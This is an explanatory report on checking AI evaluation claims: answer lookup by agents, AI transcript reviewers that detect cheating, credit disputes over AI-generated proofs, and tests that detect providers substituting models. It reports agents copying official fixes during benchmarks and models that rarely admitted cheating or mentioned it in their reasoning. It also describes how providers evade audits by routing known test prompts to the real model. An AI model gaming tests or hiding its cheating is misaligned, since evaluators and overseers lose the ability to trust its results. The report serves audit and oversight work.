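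Cutting off network access removes legitimate tools as well as answers to copy, so it can be hard to tell why an agent then fails. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot. Three AI models had copied a description from the internet. After the researchers cut off the network, each model had three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, the agent could no longer install an ordinary software library for handling 3D shapes, so it wrote its own replacement. Some of the other eight may have failed because they lacked the library.

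The same problem affects search agents. One of Perplexity's agents scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, but blocking Hugging Face alone lowered its score only modestly. If Han and colleagues had compared only the scores with and without search, they might have attributed the gains to looked-up answers, when most of the gains came from sites other than Hugging Face. Some of those sites may also have had the answers, but many would have offered ordinary facts.

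It is better to remove only the answers. An evaluator can install the usual software in advance, block only the sites with answers, and compare the results task by task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) took a similar approach, removing only the later part of each project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, although it had opened the official fix directly in only 4.7% of tasks. It may have read the fix in other ways, or chance may account for the gap between the two figures. Cursor found a drop of less than one point for the same model, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

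A system that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. After they blocked the site, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds, which is close to the eight out of 11 in Anthropic's re-run. Marking every looked-up answer wrong would therefore understate what such a system can do, and marking them all correct would overstate it.

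### Fresh questions

A private test set protects against lookup as well as memorisation, as long as nobody has put the questions online. Cursor prefers tests built from private code for this reason. Such tests also let agents keep the network access they would have in real work. An agent can still ask another model, which may be able to answer a new question as well as an old one. Private questions also lose their value with use, because a search agent sends parts of each question to outside companies, and published transcripts can contain the rest.

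A lower score on fresh questions is ambiguous, since the new questions may just be harder. Evaluators can check by giving both sets to a system with no network access whose training ended before the old questions appeared. If it scores similarly on both, difficulty is probably not the explanation.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can show whether an agent retrieved an answer. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, but reading everything soon becomes impractical. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a single task can require 100 million to a billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

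A keyword search for commands that use the network takes the least effort, but it finds harmless downloads along with suspicious ones. In a different case, Dubois and colleagues found that keywords could not reliably measure how often models refused to do tasks. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems, passed its keyword matches to a language model as leads. Models reviewed the transcripts and code from 567 runs and flagged seven. People then checked every run that a second model labelled as cheating, along with a sample of the others.

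CAISI's more elaborate system, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, uses three AI reviewers. Each receives a rubric listing the known kinds of cheating on the benchmark, with examples of what counts and what does not. The rubric also has an "other" category for new kinds of cheating and a separate flag for cheating that directly produced the solution. The reviewers also get the full transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the official fix or a competition walkthrough. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

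The reviewers made several kinds of error while CAISI was developing the system.

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Reviewers could not tell whether the agent had passed | Give them the original score |
| They mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, especially in security exercises | Give them the intended solution |
| A single reviewer sometimes raised a false alarm or missed a case | Combine the scores of several models |
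| Reviewers disagreed about borderline behaviour | Clarify the rubric and add examples |
| Vague task instructions led to false alarms | State the rules clearly in the task itself |
| Rare cheating could go unnoticed | Start with overly suspicious reviewers and have people weed out the false alarms |

Cursor, by contrast, hid the score from its auditor. This prevents the auditor from treating a pass as a sign of honest work, but CAISI's experience suggests that hiding the score also makes some transcripts harder to judge.

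Nobody yet knows how accurate these reviewers are in general. In Luo and colleagues' check, two people labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31. The AI judges matched them on all 31, but those were presumably the easier cases. Mohl and colleagues found that their own AI scanners missed some violations and that accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* has 1,000 labelled attempts for testing such judges, but only 154 are clean, so it is better suited to measuring missed cases than false alarms.

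Reviewers need to examine the agent's commands and the pages they returned, because asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Reviewing one attempt at a time can also miss patterns that appear only across many attempts, so DebugML built a tool that groups similar transcripts and searches them together.

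The number of clean transcripts needed for reassurance depends on how often the reviewer misses a case. Suppose 5% of attempts involve looking up answers and a human reviewer notices 80% of those. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of being flagged, and 75 in a row would come up clean less than 5% of the time. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend at least 75 transcripts for human reviewers, or about 120 for a scanner that catches only half the cases. The same scanner would need about 6,000 clean, genuine transcripts to rule out a rate as low as the 0.1% that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified.

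## Human guidance and borrowed ideas in AI research results

An open research problem has no answer key for an AI system to find. But people can steer the system towards the solution, and it can take its central idea from somebody else's work without giving credit. In both cases the developer may announce that its model solved the problem, and a correct solution does not confirm that claim.

The gap is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can make correctness almost certain. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People must still check that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem they care about, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. They must also check that nobody has added the conclusion as an axiom,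 which is quick because Lean can list the axioms behind any proof.

A Lean check settles whether a theorem is true, but not which system found the proof or whether it had outside help, because the checking program examines only the finished file. If a mathematician gives a model the key idea and the model fills in 100 pages of detail, the file could be identical to one from a model that thought of the idea itself or found it in a stranger's unpublished draft. The file also may not come from the system that found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model with the proof, but a different model, GPT-6 Astra, translated it into Lean.

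### First Proof, with and without supervision

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research whose solutions they have not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems, let anyone work on them with any AI system for a week and then released the answers. They set no rules for taking part and did not grade the results. In some cases they found it hard to tell how much of a solution came from the AI and how much from mathematicians guiding it.

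*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second, when the organisers ran the systems themselves.

The ten new problems ranged from computability theory to the geometry of Möbius bands. Each had a known proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system whose provider kept a record of the conversation, and not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They also tried the problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the final ten. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

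Each entry had to be a program that called publicly available models. The program received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions with no further interaction. First Proof ran each program on a fresh rented machine that First Proof controlled, collected the outputs and logs, and shut the machine down. Entrants had to let First Proof publish everything, including their code.

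Thirty referees graded the solutions, two or three per solution. They saw randomly assigned animal names instead of the systems' names, but the editors, who made the final decisions, knew which system was which. The project had also accepted donations from OpenAI, whose model was one of the entrants. The published referee reports let outsiders check whether the editors followed the referees' advice.

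| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

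The organisers counted the top two grades as passes, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil returned only nine solutions because OpenAI's service kept failing on the sixth problem. The organisers think it would plausibly have passed that problem too, which probably explains why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its single pass may understate its ability.

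Scores from the rounds aren't comparable, because the problems and models changed and the first round had no official grades. The June round was an improvement because no entrant could look at a half-finished proof and suggest a better approach, so readers can rule out that kind of help. The teams had written general instructions into their programs, but readers can see those in the published code.

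First Proof did not control the companies' endpoints, so human intervention remained possible. OpenAI supplied the prompt for its own entry, so its staff could have recognised the questions when they arrived. There is no sign that anyone intervened, and they would have had little time, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took an average of under 40 minutes on the nine problems with recorded times.

The systems borrowed ideas despite supervision. Richard Schwartz contributed the second problem, a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved and published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and kept his labels for points, but did not cite him. UCLA's system cited two older papers on the subject but not his. Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the 39 solutions.

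These faults barely affected the grades. The organisers had told referees not to grade a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. A pass therefore means the system produced a correct proof without human help during the run, but the ideas may be someone else's.

Citations are also unreliable evidence of borrowing. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement. On the first problem, two systems gave arguments close to published work by the mathematician Turetsky. The referees thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had drawn on his work, but could not be sure. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random processes took a different approach from the contributors' solution, and the referees judged it novel.

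### The Navier–Stokes dispute

First Proof accepted only systems built on public models, but companies often announce their most striking results from models that outsiders cannot run. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published one such result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time.

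The official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that the flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's model proved C and D, which settles the problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had spent about a year on closely related questions in what Buckmaster calls a personal collaboration. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down under a smooth force. They published it the night before OpenAI's announcement, with a statement from Buckmaster about his dealings with the company.

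OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to prove the forced Euler result. The dispute is over how OpenAI reached its own proof. The table shows how the work was divided, according to OpenAI.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Chose the problems, after hearing a rumour on September 1 | People |
| Gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents | People |
| Proved that the Euler equations can break down with no external force | Nearly 100 agents, in about 50 hours |
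| Moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof | People |
| Combined the most useful insights from each group and passed them on | Codex, under human direction |
| Proved versions C and D | A group of about 10,000 agents, 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Translated the proof into Lean | GPT-6 Astra, in 17 hours |

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted the effort, but they disagree about how much it revealed. OpenAI says it heard that two of Clay's prize problems had been solved and only later realised that the story concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was curious whether its own model could do the same. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information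 about his work reached the company.

A rumour that somebody has solved a problem only suggests that it is worth trying, but mention of a smooth external force would have narrowed the search. OpenAI started on every open prize problem, which fits the vaguer rumour. But Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, a post on his mathematics and physics blog, reports hearing that the news reached OpenAI from Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic, possibly with some information about methods. This is hearsay, and the messages in which OpenAI's staff first discussed the rumour would be much better evidence, especially alongside the first prompts and their timestamps.

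The next disagreement is over which ideas people gave the agents. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, but that he learned during the same call that a whole team had worked on the problem and had given the model easier ones first. OpenAI confirms in its published account that people steered the work, so it would be misleading to say that the model solved the problem from the statement alone. However, the account describes people only choosing problems, moving agents around and reusing the agents' own results, so if it is complete, nobody gave the agents the mathematical idea.

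Buckmaster found the smooth force suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. This is weak evidence of a leak, because the force is part of versions C and D, so a team that tried all four versions would have reached it anyway.

The similarity between the two teams' methods is also weak evidence. Both relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. The two mathematicians added an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or layers, to produce one that breaks down. Their method still needed a rough force, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the method there.

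Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as similar in method to the pair's work. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had proved its Euler result by totally different means, and Altman said the approaches "appear to be different". An unusual choice or a mistake that appeared in both proofs but in no published paper would be stronger evidence of borrowing than a similar method.

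The agents' transcripts could show when they first tried a layered flow with a smooth force, and whether a person had sent them a message just before. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Those prompts would have to include the summaries that Codex passed between groups, because a person could have added a hint to one of them.

The hardest question is whether the pair's private drafts, all of which they had put into Codex, helped OpenAI's model. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes his statement that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster also wrote that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is not accusing anyone.

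OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. De-identification removes names and account details, but would leave a mathematical idea in the data.

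A day later, OpenAI made a stronger claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes August 15, when the pair made their breakthrough, but the statement as quoted does not cover older prompts or anything Alpöge entered from an account of his own.

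OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could confirm the denial. The settings on the two accounts matter, because the company says it does not train on business customers' data by default and that personal users can opt out. An auditor could also check the cut-off dates of the training data, look at who had opened the pair's sessions and search the training data for distinctive passages from their drafts. Finding a passage would be strong evidence against OpenAI, but a failed search would be less conclusive, because a company can learn from conversations without copying them word for word. Willison complains that AI companies do not explain what they mean by using customers' data to improve their models.

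OpenAI could also repeat the effort with a model whose training data ended before the pair began their project. If that model succeeded with the same prompts, the drafts were not necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable. Few outsiders could afford such a test. Willison estimates that the tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

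On the public evidence, the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa explains the similarity at least as well as a leak does. Commercial rivalry makes both companies' accounts harder to trust. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge from authorship because he worked for Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, Bubeck replied that he could not consider Alpöge an independent academic once he knew that the pair had used Anthropic's models. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, fewer public, dated records will be available to help settle future disputes.

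### Other disputes over credit

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. The model had actually found existing solutions in the literature, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, and Weil deleted the post. Nobody had secretly helped the model, and the solutions may well have been correct, but the post wrongly presented them as new. This mistake is easy to make because a problem can stay on a list of open problems when the people who keep the list have missed an old paper.

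OpenAI's claims in August 2026 were harder to judge because the results were new. The company announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting proofs relied on recent work by others. One, on how tightly spheres can fit together in very high dimensions, used an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, but the argument was presented as new. The other, in the branch of algebra called group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

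Miller called the omissions systematic and said they pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI later corrected its announcement. The transcripts might show whether Astra had read the earlier papers or worked out the ideas independently. That would matter for judging the model's originality, but the papers deserved a citation either way.

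### Recording who contributed what

Woit proposes that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who announces an AI proof to explain how they got it. The explanation would cover the agents, training data, prompts and dates. Readers of his blog objected that nobody expects human mathematicians to document how an idea came to them, and that a Lean-checked proof doesn't need such an explanation. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to understand what the new tools are doing, not to make the work repeatable.

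The objection is reasonable if the announcement says only that a theorem is true. But a company that says its model proved the theorem without help is reporting the result of an experiment, and readers need to know how the company ran it.

Mathematicians have begun to organise around such demands. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for action on the problems that AI creates in mathematical research, including slow publication. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

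OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they chose to form an independent, unpaid group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Woit notes that the group also wants companies to release details of how they achieve their results. In October OpenAI released a broad range of results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the group's advice informed the release, which included procedures for revising papers and correcting citations.

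A full prompt history is the most useful of these records, but it can be enormous. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours. It would be more practical to start with everything people wrote or uploaded, then search the rest for the first appearance of the key idea.

Even a complete history can't answer some questions about what happened before it began. It could show that a researcher told the agents to try a smooth force, but not whether the researcher got the idea from a published paper or from gossip. It also doesn't list what the model learned in training.

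A scale of autonomy summarizes the history of a result in one label. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose three grades: primarily human work, collaboration between people and AI, and essentially autonomous work by AI. They rate the importance of the result separately, so that a routine theorem proved without help is not mistaken for a breakthrough. Such labels are easy to compare, but the people who did the work usually choose them, and the middle grade covers a very wide range. The Navier–Stokes proof could count as autonomous because the agents did the mathematics, or as a collaboration because people decided which results to pass on. The scale also does not measure borrowing, since a system can copy an idea from a paper without human help.

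The same researchers suggest publishing each result with a card that sets out the important exchanges between the people and the model. The table of steps in the Navier–Stokes proof is a rough version of one. A card is more informative than a grade because readers can judge for themselves whether a particular hint mattered. But the developer writes the summary and could leave out a decisive hint, and readers would need the underlying prompts to notice.

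Literature searches can detect borrowing from published work, and AI makes them easier. While choosing problems for its second round, First Proof dropped one after a language model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. A similar search might have caught the Erdős mistake before it was announced. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out borrowing, because the earlier result may use different terminology or be in an unpublished draft, which no literature search can find.

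Researchers can publish a hash of an unpublished draft and later use it to prove that they had the draft by that date. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have done this in August without revealing their method. It would have strengthened their claim to be first, which OpenAI already accepts for the forced Euler result, but it could not have shown whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the draft.

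## Checking which model answered

A benchmark score is a claim about one particular model, unlike a proof, which a mathematician can check without knowing which model wrote it. Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version of the declared one, under the declared model's name.

Providers usually substitute one model for another to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to a Llama model with 405 billion weights but answers with the 70-billion version or a quantised copy. A provider may also serve a fine-tuned variant, a copy given further training. A developer can pass off a rival's model as its own by forwarding prompts to the rival's endpoint (a wrapper). It can also keep a better version for evaluators it recognises, much as Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena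 that differed from the one it released. Some substitutions are unplanned, as when an overloaded service reroutes requests to another model.

The best-known accusation of wrapping concerns Reflection 70B. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced this fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama as the world's best open model. Outsiders who downloaded the weights got much lower scores than he had reported. He blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers a private endpoint, which scored higher. Users then found signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was answering. The endpoint sometimes identified itself as Claude, and later it seemed to delete that word from its replies.

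Shumer apologised for announcing the model too soon. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, later attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in his test code and denied using Claude or filtering words. Anyone can use the published weights to confirm that the released model did not achieve the announced scores, but the weights don't show what ran behind the private endpoint, which is still disputed.

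### The audit of resellers

Researchers may also report results from a substituted model without knowing it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. They examined the public code of papers at two conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model through an endpoint used such a reseller. They then searched for those resellers' addresses elsewhere and found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them.

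The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to set prompts with the answers of known models. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than they should have. The researchers did not test the models at the other 14 services, so the fingerprint failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

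Some of the 11 failures are stronger evidence of substitution than others. In four, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which a service trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. At two services, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. But those endpoints scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small should do far worse. The check picks the closest model in its library, so a mismatch is better evidence that something has changed than of which model replaced the original. The evidence against one service's GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because its answers matched the cheap open model Qwen2.5-7B and its AIME score also fell sharply.

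An endpoint can also pass the check and still give misleading scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% at Google's own endpoint. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the right weights but reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

### Asking the model its name

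Asking an endpoint which model it is proves little, because the answer depends on the model's training and on any hidden instructions from the provider. When Cai and colleagues used such instructions to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without these instructions, the models named only their family and developer. When the researchers asked about size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

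A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training text included ChatGPT's answers.

### Comparing samples of text

An auditor can learn more by collecting many answers and comparing them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Two genuine copies will rarely give identical text, so the auditor must test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

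Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In their main experiments, they gave a model the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each from the trusted copy and ten from the suspect one. The similarity of two continuations, k, is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If x and x′ come from the trusted copy and y and y′ from the endpoint, the discrepancy is

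average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose continuations from the same source agree at 30% of positions on average, and continuations from different sources at 26%. The discrepancy is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.52 = 0.08. If both sources were the same model, it would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether chance could plausibly explain a discrepancy of 0.08. The auditor pools the continuations for each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a discrepancy of 0.08 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

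In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models, and 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Azure's four passed, as did all of those run by Together AI, which one of the researchers co-founded. An endpoint could fail because the company had compressed the model, added a hidden watermark, used a wrong setting or served a different model. But some endpoints differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model would.

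A provider that suspects an audit can easily spot prompts that are each repeated ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once. They generate 100 answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the model, score every answer by how predictable its words are to that copy, and note where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over 100 prompts, too many ranks at one end or in the middle indicate a different model.

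This test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in formatting. A Hugging Face endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, and the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that rate fell to 21%.

### Log-probabilities and fingerprints

Some endpoints return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and average the log-probabilities over ten requests. They then compare the averages with earlier ones. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it was cheap enough for the team to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months.

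Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The test also responds to harmless changes in hardware or software. Since it compares an endpoint with its own past, a provider that has served the wrong model from the start would pass.

Fingerprint prompts are questions that different models answer in characteristic ways. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. The model's answer may be wrong, but it still helps identify the model if it is the same every time and other models answer differently. The auditor first records answers from the developer's official endpoint, so the method works even for models whose weights are not public. The auditor then asks the reseller the same questions and counts the disagreements.

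*AgentProv* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents, identifying a model by the tools it chooses in fixed situations. The paper reports that this method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

The detection rates in the table are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own substitutes.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Queries or cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
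| Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues | Text from a trusted copy | About 250 queries, under $1 | Median of 77.4% for compressed and otherwise altered copies |
| Rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues | The weights, run locally | 100 queries | Averaged over all diverted shares of traffic, 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies |
| Log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities and an earlier reading | 10 one-token queries, or $0.14 for a year of hourly checks | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time (Model Equality Testing: 67%) |
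| LLMmap fingerprints, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used them | A library of known models' answers | At least 24 queries recommended | 95% of known substitutions, with 3% false alarms |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints, Fang and colleagues | The official endpoint | About 100 to 700 questions, up to $0.67 | All 155 substitutions by a model of the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 trials |

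False alarms may be much more common in practice. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials on honest endpoints with ordinary variations, such as an added instruction to act as a customer-support agent. Their own method raised no false alarms, but Model Equality Testing raised 29 and LLMmap raised 19. Fang and colleagues had an interest in their rivals doing badly, and Model Equality Testing was designed to detect any change in the output. Still, the reseller audit used LLMmap to get its 46% failure rate, so that figure may be too high. Fang and colleagues also used their own method to test 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were listed as Claude models.

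The two audits also had different results on whether paying more helps. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. Fang and colleagues tested seven platforms that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. The second comparison seems more informative because it holds the platform and model constant.

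### When only some queries go to another model

A provider can make detection much harder by diverting only a fraction q of queries to a cheaper model. If P is the distribution of the real model's answers and R that of the substitute, users receive the mixture (1 − q)P + qR. This differs from P by q(R − P), so every average difference that an auditor might measure shrinks by a factor of q. (Maximum mean discrepancy as Gao and colleagues define it is a squared distance, so it shrinks by q².)

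If a provider diverts a fraction q of queries to another model, the difference the auditor is looking for shrinks to q times its full size. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting the smaller difference equally clearly takes roughly 1/q² times as many samples. At 10%, a test that took 250 queries would take 100 times as many, or 25,000. Even the most expensive Wikipedia test by Gao and colleagues would cost only $14 instead of $0.14, but the auditor would have to send each of the 25 prompts 1,000 times, which the provider would almost certainly notice.

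The number of queries an auditor needs rises more slowly as the diverted fraction, q, falls if some of the substitute's answers would almost never come from the real model. Suppose 80% of its answers are like this. With 10% of queries diverted, each query has an 8% chance of exposing the substitute, so 36 queries give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. With 5% diverted, the auditor needs 74 queries, about twice as many, so the number grows roughly as 1/q.

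Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for such answers by asking endpoints for random digits and strings, because each model deviates from randomness in its own way. For typical pairs of commercial models that their method could tell apart, about 64 queries were enough when the provider diverted 5% of requests, and 32 when it diverted 10%. Closely related models were much harder to separate. Even for distinct models, a stricter version of the method again needed samples in proportion to 1/q². The team would use this version in a real audit because it guards better against false alarms.

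Small diversions are even harder to detect because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature, add default instructions or penalise repetition, usually without documenting it, and an auditor has to tolerate these differences to avoid false accusations. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two earlier tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, to tolerate them. With 200 queries and 10% of traffic diverted, neither adjusted test detected any diversion.

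The company's own test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, because honest settings tend to shift all of them together. It then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. The test detected 33% to 100% of diversions to the main substitutes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. But in one setting it almost always missed an older release of the same model.

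### Providers that try to evade the tests

Cai and colleagues tested how well existing checks detect model substitution when the provider is trying to hide it. In earlier work, software trained to recognise models by their writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it did no better than guessing at telling four models from their own quantised (compressed) copies. Benchmark scores were little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Model Equality Testing could detect a compressed copy of a large model when the copy answered every query. When only 20% of queries went to the copy, the test flagged the endpoint about as rarely as it would flag one serving only the original model.

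A provider that recognises the test can defeat most of these checks without using any statistics. It can keep a list of well-known benchmark questions and identity prompts, send those to the real model, and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. It can also stop returning log-probabilities.

Exact comparison of outputs fails even when an endpoint runs the right model, because small numerical differences between machines can change a word and then everything after it. Cai and colleagues compared several commercial endpoints with their own copies of the models on 100 questions. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which should remove the randomness, but the outputs never matched exactly. Numerical differences between machines also change log-probabilities.

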